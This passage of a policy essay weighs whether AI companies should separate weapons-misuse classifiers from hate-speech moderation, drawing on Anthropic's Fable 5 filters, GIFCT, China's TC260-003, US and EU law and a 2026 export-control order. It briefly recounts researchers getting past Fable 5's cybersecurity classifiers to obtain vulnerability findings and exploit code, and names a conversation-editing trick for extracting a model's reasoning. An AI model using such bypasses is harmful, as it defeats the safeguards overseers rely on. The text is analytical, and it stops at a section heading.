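The restriction has also spread to a second line of models. Opus 5.5 has a classifier for frontier AI development, which its predecessor, Opus 5, lacks. When the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier blocks a request before any answer appears, Anthropic charges for the request to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for such early blocks by its other classifiers, and explains that these three have the lowest false-positive rates.

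The hidden limits are good evidence that a company will extend "safety" measures to an area where it has a commercial interest. But limits on help with chip design wouldn't stop anyone from writing an essay attacking Anthropic, so they are poor evidence that a company will use such measures against lawful opinions.

Governments can also cause a filtering system to grow. After a US order took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic brought the model back with an additional classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases. The addition only enforces restrictions that Fable 5 already had.

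### Thirty days of stored conversations

Fable 5 also came with a rule that Anthropic would keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule applied even to business customers that could previously use Claude under "zero data retention", where Anthropic stores nothing after answering.

The data storage rule lets automated systems look for patterns that a classifier would miss. An attacker could split a project among ten accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for storing data: this kind of misuse, and stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without a record of normal activity.

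A company holding valuable data might find another use for it. In June, Thompson thought Anthropic would eventually train on the stored data, and noted that it hadn't given the data to a third party to rule that out. Anthropic says that it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. There is no sign that it has broken this promise, though customers can't verify what happens inside its systems.

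Anthropic relaxed the rule in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Under the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, businesses can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the data, but warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention.

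More than 100 business customers, including large banks, helped design the arrangement. Thompson and Sharp, in *This Week in Stratechery*, attributed it to Anthropic's need to make money and strong competition from OpenAI. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Competition therefore seems to have limited this expansion, at least for customers whose business Anthropic needed.

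For everyone else, 30-day retention is still the default for all the Fable and Mythos models, including the 5.2 versions from November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Businesses can qualify for a zero-retention option, but it is temporary and Anthropic can withdraw it. The real-time classifiers run whether or not data is retained.

### The terrorist-content database

Social media companies have a longer record to examine. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members include Facebook, Microsoft and YouTube, runs a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. If one company adds the hash of a beheading video, the others can check whether the same video is on their sites. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match files that look similar.

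GIFCT describes how the database grew:

- At first it covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list.
- In 2019 it added footage that attackers made of their own attacks.
- After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and links to pages that host terrorist material.

The database built from the UN list held largely Islamist material and dealt mainly with al Qaeda and Islamic State. Culliford (2021) reported that the expansion would draw on lists from Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance, and add content from neo-Nazis and from the Proud Boys and the Three Percenters, two far-right groups involved in American domestic politics.

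GIFCT's expansion of its database is a clear case of spread, but it happened because GIFCT's advisers and partners widely thought the old scope was too narrow, as The Hill's *Tech coalition expands tracking of extremist content* reported. A database that covers violent Islamists but leaves out violent white supremacists isn't neutral, even if it looks cautious, so somebody who objects to filters that favor one side should sometimes want a filter to cover more.

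The expansion also had limits. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), material from a group that isn't on the UN list, unless it comes from a major attack, has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't come from a government body.
2. It carries a logo, slogan or other mark of a violent extremist group or ideology.
3. Hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation is central to the group's beliefs.
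4. The content itself calls for violence in support of those beliefs.

The third condition adds hate to the rules, but the fourth excludes much hateful speech, such as a racist pamphlet that doesn't call for violence. So after five years of growth, the written rules still concerned violence.

Outsiders can read the criteria but can't look through the database to see what companies have added, because nobody can turn a hash back into the original picture. This makes it harder to check whether members follow the criteria. Members can record that they disagree with a label, and each decides for itself what to do about a match.

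### China's single list

In China, political screening didn't grow out of a weapons filter. The government's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, told providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination. A technical standard published in 2024, TC260-003, turned such duties into a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- **Violating core socialist values (8 risks):** inciting subversion of state power, harming national security or the country's image, inciting separatism, promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, promoting violence or obscenity, spreading false and harmful information, and other content that the law prohibits.
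- **Discrimination (9):** by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and other kinds.
- **Commercial violations (5):** such as infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets and competing unfairly.
- **Violating other people's rights (7):** such as harming their health or reputation, or exposing private information.
- **Failing the needs of specialised services (2):** giving inaccurate or unreliable answers in areas such as medical information.

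The first group includes criticism of the political system alongside terrorism and pornography. Providers also have to test the first two groups together, using a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. It has to refuse at least 95% of a sample. A second bank contains questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Some of them are about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass just by blocking all political questions.

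The 31 risks listed in China's TC260-003 do not include help with making a biological or chemical weapon, although the standard elsewhere tells providers to watch for it. A national standard based on TC260-003 took effect in November 2025.

Guard models reflect this list to some extent. Besides its political label, Qwen3Guard covers personal information and copyright, which are also on the standard's list. But the political label is much narrower than the standard's first group, and GLiGuard, which was not developed in China, has a similar one.

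The Chinese government ordered political screening directly, and presumably would have done so even if no company had ever built a classifier for nerve agents. China's case is a serious warning about what governments can require, but it isn't evidence that weapons filters lead to political ones.

### Filters that became narrower

A filter's scope can also shrink. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter cut fallbacks sharply, and Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter with Fable 5.1. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of that drop came from Anthropic now allowing searches for software vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

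In the same release, Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation. New developer accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, a known way to extract that thinking. This product restriction doesn't need a classifier.

The filters that annoyed many paying customers got narrower, while the defences against copying got stronger. Some of that difference is innocent, since the company should fix a filter that wrongly blocks a biology student's question but has good reason to block a network of fake accounts. Still, the difference suggests that filters are likely to expand where a restriction helps the company and few of its customers notice.

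### Why separate models are a weak barrier

One response is to keep the weapons classifier technically separate, so that nobody can use it to restrict speech. A classifier that has learned only about pathogens won't flag satire. To make a classifier like Anthropic's flag a new topic, a company has to write new rules, generate examples, retrain and test, so separation does add some work.

A policy-conditioned classifier removes most of that work. Suppose that a company gives one this policy:

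> Flag any request for a method of making a nerve agent.

An employee could add a second line on the first day:

> Flag any argument that this company exaggerates the dangers of AI.

A model given a second rule might apply it badly, but a censor may not mind a few extra false positives. Anyone can download such a model, so a company that restricts access to its weapons classifier can still set up a political one the same day.

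Another weakness is that separate classifiers would not have prevented the hidden limits on Fable 5. Anthropic could weaken answers by changing the prompt or steering the model, without retraining a weapons classifier. The limits were stopped because Anthropic disclosed them in a paragraph of a 319-page system card, and outsiders read it within hours and objected loudly. Without that paragraph, users might have taken much longer to notice.

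## Do laws and governments treat the two jobs differently?

In the US, the First Amendment protects most hate speech from government punishment, while teaching someone to make a nerve agent can be a federal crime. The legal difference is smaller for the material that classifiers block, because most of what a weapons classifier blocks is also legal.

### Hate speech and dangerous instructions in US law

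The First Amendment has no general exception for hate speech. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court sided with a church whose members had picketed a marine's funeral with anti-gay signs. The government can punish true threats, and under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) it can punish speech intended to cause imminent lawbreaking and likely to do so. A message promising to burn down a particular mosque tonight could be a criminal threat, but a racist joke couldn't. OpenAI's "hate/threatening" category therefore includes some speech that the government could punish, while its plain "hate" category covers almost entirely legal speech.

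Weapons instructions get less protection, but only in some circumstances. A federal statute from 1999, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), covers information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. Teaching or distributing it is a crime in two situations:

- The teacher intends the information to further a federal crime of violence.
- The teacher gives it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

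The maximum sentence is 20 years. A lecturer who explains to a class how sarin attacks the nervous system does not violate this statute, even if a student later misuses the lesson. It is also legal for the vaccine researcher with the failing virus culture to ask for help, and for a colleague to give it. Because a classifier usually can't determine a user's intent, it blocks many requests that would be legal to answer.

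It is unclear how the statute applies to chatbots. Suppose a user writes that he wants to gas a railway station, and the chatbot gives him a method. A human who answered him would be committing a serious crime. But a chatbot isn't a legal person, and perhaps nobody at the company read the exchange, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company knew. The case would be stronger if a classifier had flagged the user for weeks and staff had ignored the flags.

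Courts have rarely had to decide how much further the government can go. The most famous case is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked it out from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article because it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, though he accepted that nobody could build one in a basement by following it. This is essentially the uplift argument that AI companies now make about expert teams and biological weapons.

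The precedent is weak, though, because it comes from a single trial judge applying a law specific to nuclear secrets, and no appeals court ruled on it. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.

Paladin Enterprises published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed its instructions murdered three people. After the murders, the victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, holding that the First Amendment doesn't protect a publisher who deliberately helps criminals with detailed instructions. Paladin later settled.

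Paladin gave the families unusual help by conceding, for the purposes of the argument, that it had intended criminals to use the book. An AI company is unlikely to concede that. A company that runs a weapons classifier can also cite it as evidence that it was trying to prevent criminal use, which gives it a legal reason to have one.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training or expert advice, even training in how to settle disputes peacefully. A narrow law that made chatbots withhold detailed help with a nerve agent might therefore survive a constitutional challenge, but a law that made them refuse racist jokes almost certainly wouldn't, because it would target a viewpoint.

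### Company filters and government pressure

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can block a lawful joke or a lawful virology question without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

Companies may have a constitutional right to filter. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large social networks could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that choosing what appears in a feed is expression, and that a state can't override those choices to get a political balance it prefers.

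It's uncertain whether this reasoning covers classifiers and chatbots. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what counts as hateful. With a policy-conditioned classifier, a human at least writes the definition. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she wasn't yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

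A company's filtering can become a constitutional problem when officials force it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech they dislike. A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* showed how hard coercion can be to prove. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, mainly because they couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials. It didn't decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional. A chatbot user would have an even weaker case, because there would be no deleted post to use as evidence.

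These rules also apply to weapons filters. An official who used threats to make a company block all discussion of virology would be suppressing a great deal of protected speech, even if the official was worried about bioweapons.

### Europe's two sets of rules

European governments can ban hate speech, and many do. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to make it a crime to publicly incite hatred or violence against people because of their race, religion or ethnic origin. Germany goes further and bans Holocaust denial in most public settings.

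The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online services must handle content that is illegal under such laws, but it doesn't define hate speech itself. Anyone can report a post, and the service has to act on the report. If it removes the post, it must tell the author why, and on larger platforms the author can appeal. The largest platforms must also assess the risks they create, including risks to free expression. The DSA mainly covers services that host or search other people's content, so it is poorly suited to a chatbot's private answers.

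The AI Act covers weapons risk by requiring companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lays out one way to comply and names four such risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its suggested safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and giving some users access before others.

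The EU's code doesn't list hate speech among its four risks, so the EU mostly keeps the two jobs apart. The exception is harmful manipulation, one of the four, which includes using AI to distort the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. A filter against that would have to judge political messages, so critics concerned about viewpoint bias have more reason to worry about this risk category than about the CBRN rules.

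Europe's hate-speech rules also give users more protection than the code does. If a platform deletes a German user's post, the user can demand reasons and appeal, but the code gives no comparable right to a biologist whose question an AI company blocks.

### California and New York

California has tried to regulate both jobs through disclosure. A 2022 law made large social networks tell the state how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California then agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

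California's law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if an AI model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, including expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

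SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from other sources, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook doesn't create such a risk, however alarming the subject. This exclusion is a legal version of the uplift test, and it would be very odd in a rule about hate speech.

SB 53's disclosure requirements could face the same First Amendment objection as the 2022 law. California would have a better answer this time, because a company can describe its tests for weapons risk without taking a position on which opinions are hateful.

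New York also has separate laws for the two jobs. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach to catastrophic risk but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Its Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social networks to report how they moderate hate speech, and X sued over that law too.

Both states' AI laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. The order singled out laws that make models alter "truthful outputs", a complaint about anti-discrimination rules. It also criticized forced disclosures that violate the First Amendment, an argument the administration could use against a law on weapons risk. According to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, a June 2026 federal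 order on AI security built on this one.

### How Washington split the two jobs

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, opposed rules about speech and supported tests for weapons risk. It recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. It also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) help test advanced models for cyber and CBRN risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the center the month before, and complained about censorship when he did. *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists promoting free speech in AI systems along with national security assessments and biosecurity measures.

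On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, and its examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

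The order applies only to what the government buys, and the government has much more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. Companies can still sell whatever models they like to everyone else. But federal contracts are valuable, and few companies will want to maintain models with different political leanings for the government and the public. The order also names one ideology as destructive, which fits poorly with its goal of neutrality. Neither of its principles would give a company a reason to remove a filter for nerve agents.

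Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order doesn't mention hate speech or misinformation.

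The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license for Fable 5. This did not formally contradict the order, because another part of it preserves the powers agencies already had.

### The export-control order against Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the model's cybersecurity classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

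The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, who claimed that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

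Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for any foreign national, including those living in the US and working at Anthropic, to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

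Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear standards.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same exploit. If that's right, the bypass provided almost no uplift. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but CAISI's researchers had also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the original and revised versions were extraordinarily strong.

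The government had some reason to act quickly. A credible company had warned it about a model whose unrestricted version was better at hacking than nearly any human, and officials couldn't know over a weekend whether a more serious flaw would follow the small one. A worldwide shutdown was still a drastic response to a problem that officials had apparently not described to Anthropic in writing.

#### Was a chatbot's answer an export?

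The letter relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods, software and technical information. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department temporarily control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

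Giving a foreigner a copy of a model's weights would probably count as an export, but a Fable 5 user receives only answers. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

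The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone collects enough of a model's answers to train a rival model. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules don't treat finished software as source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the software. If that possibility doesn't change how the rules treat ordinary software, it's hard to see why it should change how they treat a chatbot.

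Export law also has exceptions that reflect free-speech concerns, such as one for widely published software. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials that the government can't restrict in this way. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to rule.

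#### The stronger classifier

On June 26 the government let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners before a wider release. A request like that is much harder to refuse when a competitor lost its best product two weeks earlier.

The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its additional classifier to block Amazon's technique. The company acknowledged that this classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that people complained after the return about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. The biology complaints probably had little to do with the new classifier, since Fable 5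 had blocked nearly all biology from the start.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same.

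In this case, government pressure clearly made a filter broader, and the filter blocked some lawful coding requests as a result. This partly supports the critics who fear that officials will use AI companies to restrict what people can do. But nobody in the administration is known to have objected to Fable 5's opinions, and the new classifier was aimed at hacking.

Politics may still have influenced the decision. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require such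 a review (S&P Global, 2026). A published standard that applied to every company would have made favoritism easier to rule out.

### Federal action since June

The White House has mostly relied on voluntary agreements since then. In August it met AI companies to discuss government reviews of new models before launch, but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Without those details, outsiders can't check whether officials asked only about weapons and hacking, which is a problem for anyone worried about hidden pressure.

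In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts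 work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but it is building a system for companies to report hacks and jailbreaks to the government.

Some members of Congress have made the same distinction. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June defined AI security risk to include help with CBRN or offensive cyber weapons and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The administration hasn't given up export controls, which it used in June. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handles the task force's relations with AI companies, said in October that they were an appropriate way to keep the companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his boast that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull its model. Such an order takes away the whole model, including its help with essays and tax returns,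 so an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could badly damage it while citing only security.

A new export rule in November didn't settle whether the government has this power over models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule concerns remote access to advanced chips and servers, such as a Chinese company renting a data center in a third country. It is still unclear whether a foreigner who sends a question to a chatbot is receiving an American export.

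## Would separating the two weaken the censorship charge?

Separating weapons filters from speech filters would give a company a good answer to one version of the censorship charge, that its weapons filters favor a political viewpoint. It would do much less to answer the complaint that a few companies decide who may know what, because a weapons filter run by a separate team still withholds knowledge. It would also leave the rules on hate speech as disputed as before.

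### Five degrees of separation

If a company blocks both racist abuse and help with making nerve agents, critics may call all of it censorship. The table lists five ways to separate the two jobs, from weakest to strongest.

| Degree | What changes | What it helps to answer | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | One model returns different codes for hate and weapons | Confusion about which rule blocked a message | All four versions of the charge |
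| Separate written policies | Each job has its own rules | The claim that the weapons filter favors a viewpoint, if outsiders can read the rules | The company still decides, can add rules and can give in to officials |
| Separate classifiers | Each job has its own training data and weights | A small part of the claim that weapons filters will acquire other uses | The company can still build or download another classifier |
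| Separate teams and public reports | Each job has its own staff and publishes its own record | The claims about new uses and government pressure, because changes become easier to spot | The company still decides who may know what |
| Outside control | A body outside the company writes the weapons policy or must approve changes to it | The claim that companies decide who may know what | Somebody still decides, and it may be a government |

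Separate labels do the least to weaken the censorship charge. Llama Guard 4 already returns one code for weapons and another for hate, so a developer can tell a user which rule to contest. But Meta wrote both definitions, and the same model applies them.

If the company publishes separate policies, a critic could check whether the weapons rules contain anything political, such as a ban on questions about a laboratory origin for Covid-19. If both policies are secret, outsiders learn nothing from the separation.

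Separate classifiers mainly prevent accidental side effects when a company retrains one filter. They do little to stop a company from deliberately misusing a filter, because the company has easier ways to block a new topic.

Separating the teams would do more to weaken the charge if each team regularly published its number of blocks by topic, its error rate, changes to its policy and requests from officials. If the spring report listed pathogens and nerve agents, and the autumn report added "claims about vaccine safety", critics would have evidence that the blocking had spread to new topics, which they now mostly lack. The reports matter more than the separation because both teams work for the same chief executive, who can overrule either one.

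Outside control is the only degree of separation that takes the decision away from the company. But if a government agency controls the policy, officials can set it themselves without having to pressure anyone. An independent board avoids that problem, though Sacks's reaction to independent evaluators suggests that some critics would see its members as activists.

AI companies are far from having their weapons policies controlled by outsiders, and even outside checks are inconsistent. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it let third parties review a near-final version for several other risks, such as those from autonomous behavior. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute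 didn't get to test the model before release. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers early safeguards and classifier data so they could look for ways around the safeguards.

### The case for separation

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a post called *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He described alignment research as trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Companies were using the same techniques to make chatbots inoffensive, and Christiano feared that people who disliked the result would turn against alignment itself. He wasn't writing about weapons filters, but people who dislike speech rules could easily turn against such filters too.

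Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, began calling his cause "AI notkilleveryoneism" to distinguish it from milder kinds of safety work. The phrase is ugly, but it would be hard to confuse with moderating offensive content.

Governments have tried something similar. In February 2025, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US renamed its institute four months later, so politicians on both the left and the right have seen some advantage in separating serious risks from disputes about bias and speech.

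One of the three main arguments for separating them is political. A libertarian who thinks that chatbots should write racist jokes may still want them to withhold nerve-agent recipes. If a company presents both restrictions together as "safety", he has to accept or reject both, and weapons filters lose supporters over an unrelated dispute.

The two policies may also need to diverge. The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that tested chatbots' refusals in early 2024, argues that chatbots need looser speech rules than social networks do. *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output*, Jotup's repost of its article, explains that people rarely see hateful text from a chatbot unless they ask for it, whereas a social network distributes posts publicly. That is a good reason to loosen rules on hate speech in private chats, but it doesn't apply to weapons, because a method for making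 sarin is dangerous even if only one person reads it. A company that accepts both points should loosen its speech rules as it moves from posts to chats and keep its weapons rules strict.

Separation would also make the dispute easier to settle. A critic can now cite a blocked biology question as evidence of political bias, and a company can cite the danger of bioweapons when someone complains about its filters in general. With separate records, the company would have to defend its speech rules without referring to bioweapons.

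### The case against

The simplest objection to separating the two is cost. Large companies can now add classifiers cheaply, but keeping two sets of specialists, test data, reports and appeals is not cheap.

A more serious problem is that some messages will fall between the filters. Suppose that a message scores 0.4 for hate and 0.4 for weapons, and that each filter blocks anything above 0.5. If the scores were true probabilities and independent of each other, the chance that the message broke at least one policy would be:

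1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64

The message is more likely than not to break a rule, yet both filters let it through. A company can fix this by sending messages with middling scores from both filters to a reviewer who checks for every kind of violation. But then the filters have to share their scores, so they are less separate than the company claims.

Some harms also fall under both content moderation and catastrophic misuse. For example, a user might ask for a pamphlet urging followers to poison members of a religious minority, with a section on which poison to use. Hate-speech specialists and chemists could each judge only part of that request. Incitement to mass violence is most dangerous when it comes with a workable method, so one team that understands both, or two teams that talk to each other, should review the request.

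The hardest case is a user who has spent a week writing about how much he hates that minority, and who then asks an ordinary question about toxic gases. The question alone is harmless, but the earlier messages are the best available evidence of what he wants to do with the answer, and a human chemist who knew about them would refuse to help. A strictly separate weapons filter would ignore them, but using them would restrict what he can learn because of opinions he has expressed, which is very close to the profiling that Sacks warned about. A company has to choose between missing some warning signs and giving its critics a much stronger argument. It could reduce this problem by counting only threats and statements of intent, not offensive opinions, but the boundary between them will sometimes be unclear.

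Separation could also deprive the people who build weapons filters of useful experience. In the podcast episode *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Sullivan argued that trust-and-safety staff should have a larger part in making AI products safe. He heads an industry partnership on trust and safety, so he has an interest in that conclusion. But these staff have spent years dealing with users who probe for gaps, and he worried that without them AI companies would repeat mistakes that social media companies made long ago.

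Finally, critics may not believe the separation is real. Sullivan mentioned that many people who lost trust-and-safety jobs at Twitter and elsewhere now work for vendors, universities or AI projects. The Foundation for Freedom Online already treats one such career as evidence that AI safety is social media moderation under another name. If a company moved its moderators into a new "catastrophic risk" department, critics who track people's careers would notice and conclude, sometimes correctly, that only the name had changed.

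### Testing the idea on real cases

#### Fable 5

The classifiers that Anthropic added to Fable 5 covered subjects such as biology and hacking but not hate speech, and critics still called them censorship. This comes fairly close to a natural experiment in separating misuse blocking from content moderation.

MRC Free Speech America knew which subjects triggered a fallback, because it quoted Anthropic's own list of them. It also acknowledged that direct censorship on social media had largely declined, and presented Fable's filters as a new kind of censorship that could replace it. Its complaint therefore didn't depend on a hate-speech filter or on any shared machinery. Conservatives weren't the only people who objected. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions, though objecting to a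 filter is not the same as calling it censorship.

So separate classifiers are not enough to prevent the charge. But the case doesn't show that separation is useless, because Fable 5's biology filter was also far too broad when it launched. A filter that blocks a question about mitochondria invites complaints even if it is separate from the company's speech rules. Anthropic was also already in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration, which may have made Sacks, a former member of the administration, less forgiving. A fairer test would be a company with few political enemies whose weapons filter blocked almost nothing except requests for real weapons help.

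#### Grok

Elon Musk has complained for years about "woke" AI, and his company xAI promotes its chatbot Grok as an alternative. Yet Grok refused most of the dual-use protein-design prompts in tests by Weidener and colleagues.

This is good evidence against the idea that only people with progressive politics want chatbots to withhold weapons help. It is weaker evidence about xAI's filters, since a refusal can come from the main model. It also doesn't show xAI's motives, which could include fear of lawsuits as well as concern about attacks. The complaint about corporate power is unaffected, because xAI's users have no more say over its weapons rules than Anthropic's users have over Anthropic's.

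Critics may mind a weapons filter less when they like the company's politics, or when it blocks fewer harmless prompts. Grok blocked far fewer harmless prompts than recent Claude models did, and a user who never encounters the filter has no reason to complain about it. The two companies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

xAI didn't manage without speech rules either. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X, the company deleted posts and announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted. Those posts were public, so this doesn't show that a private chatbot needs the same rule. It does suggest that even a company opposed to "woke" moderation will end up doing both jobs.

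#### Leaflets about kings and presidents

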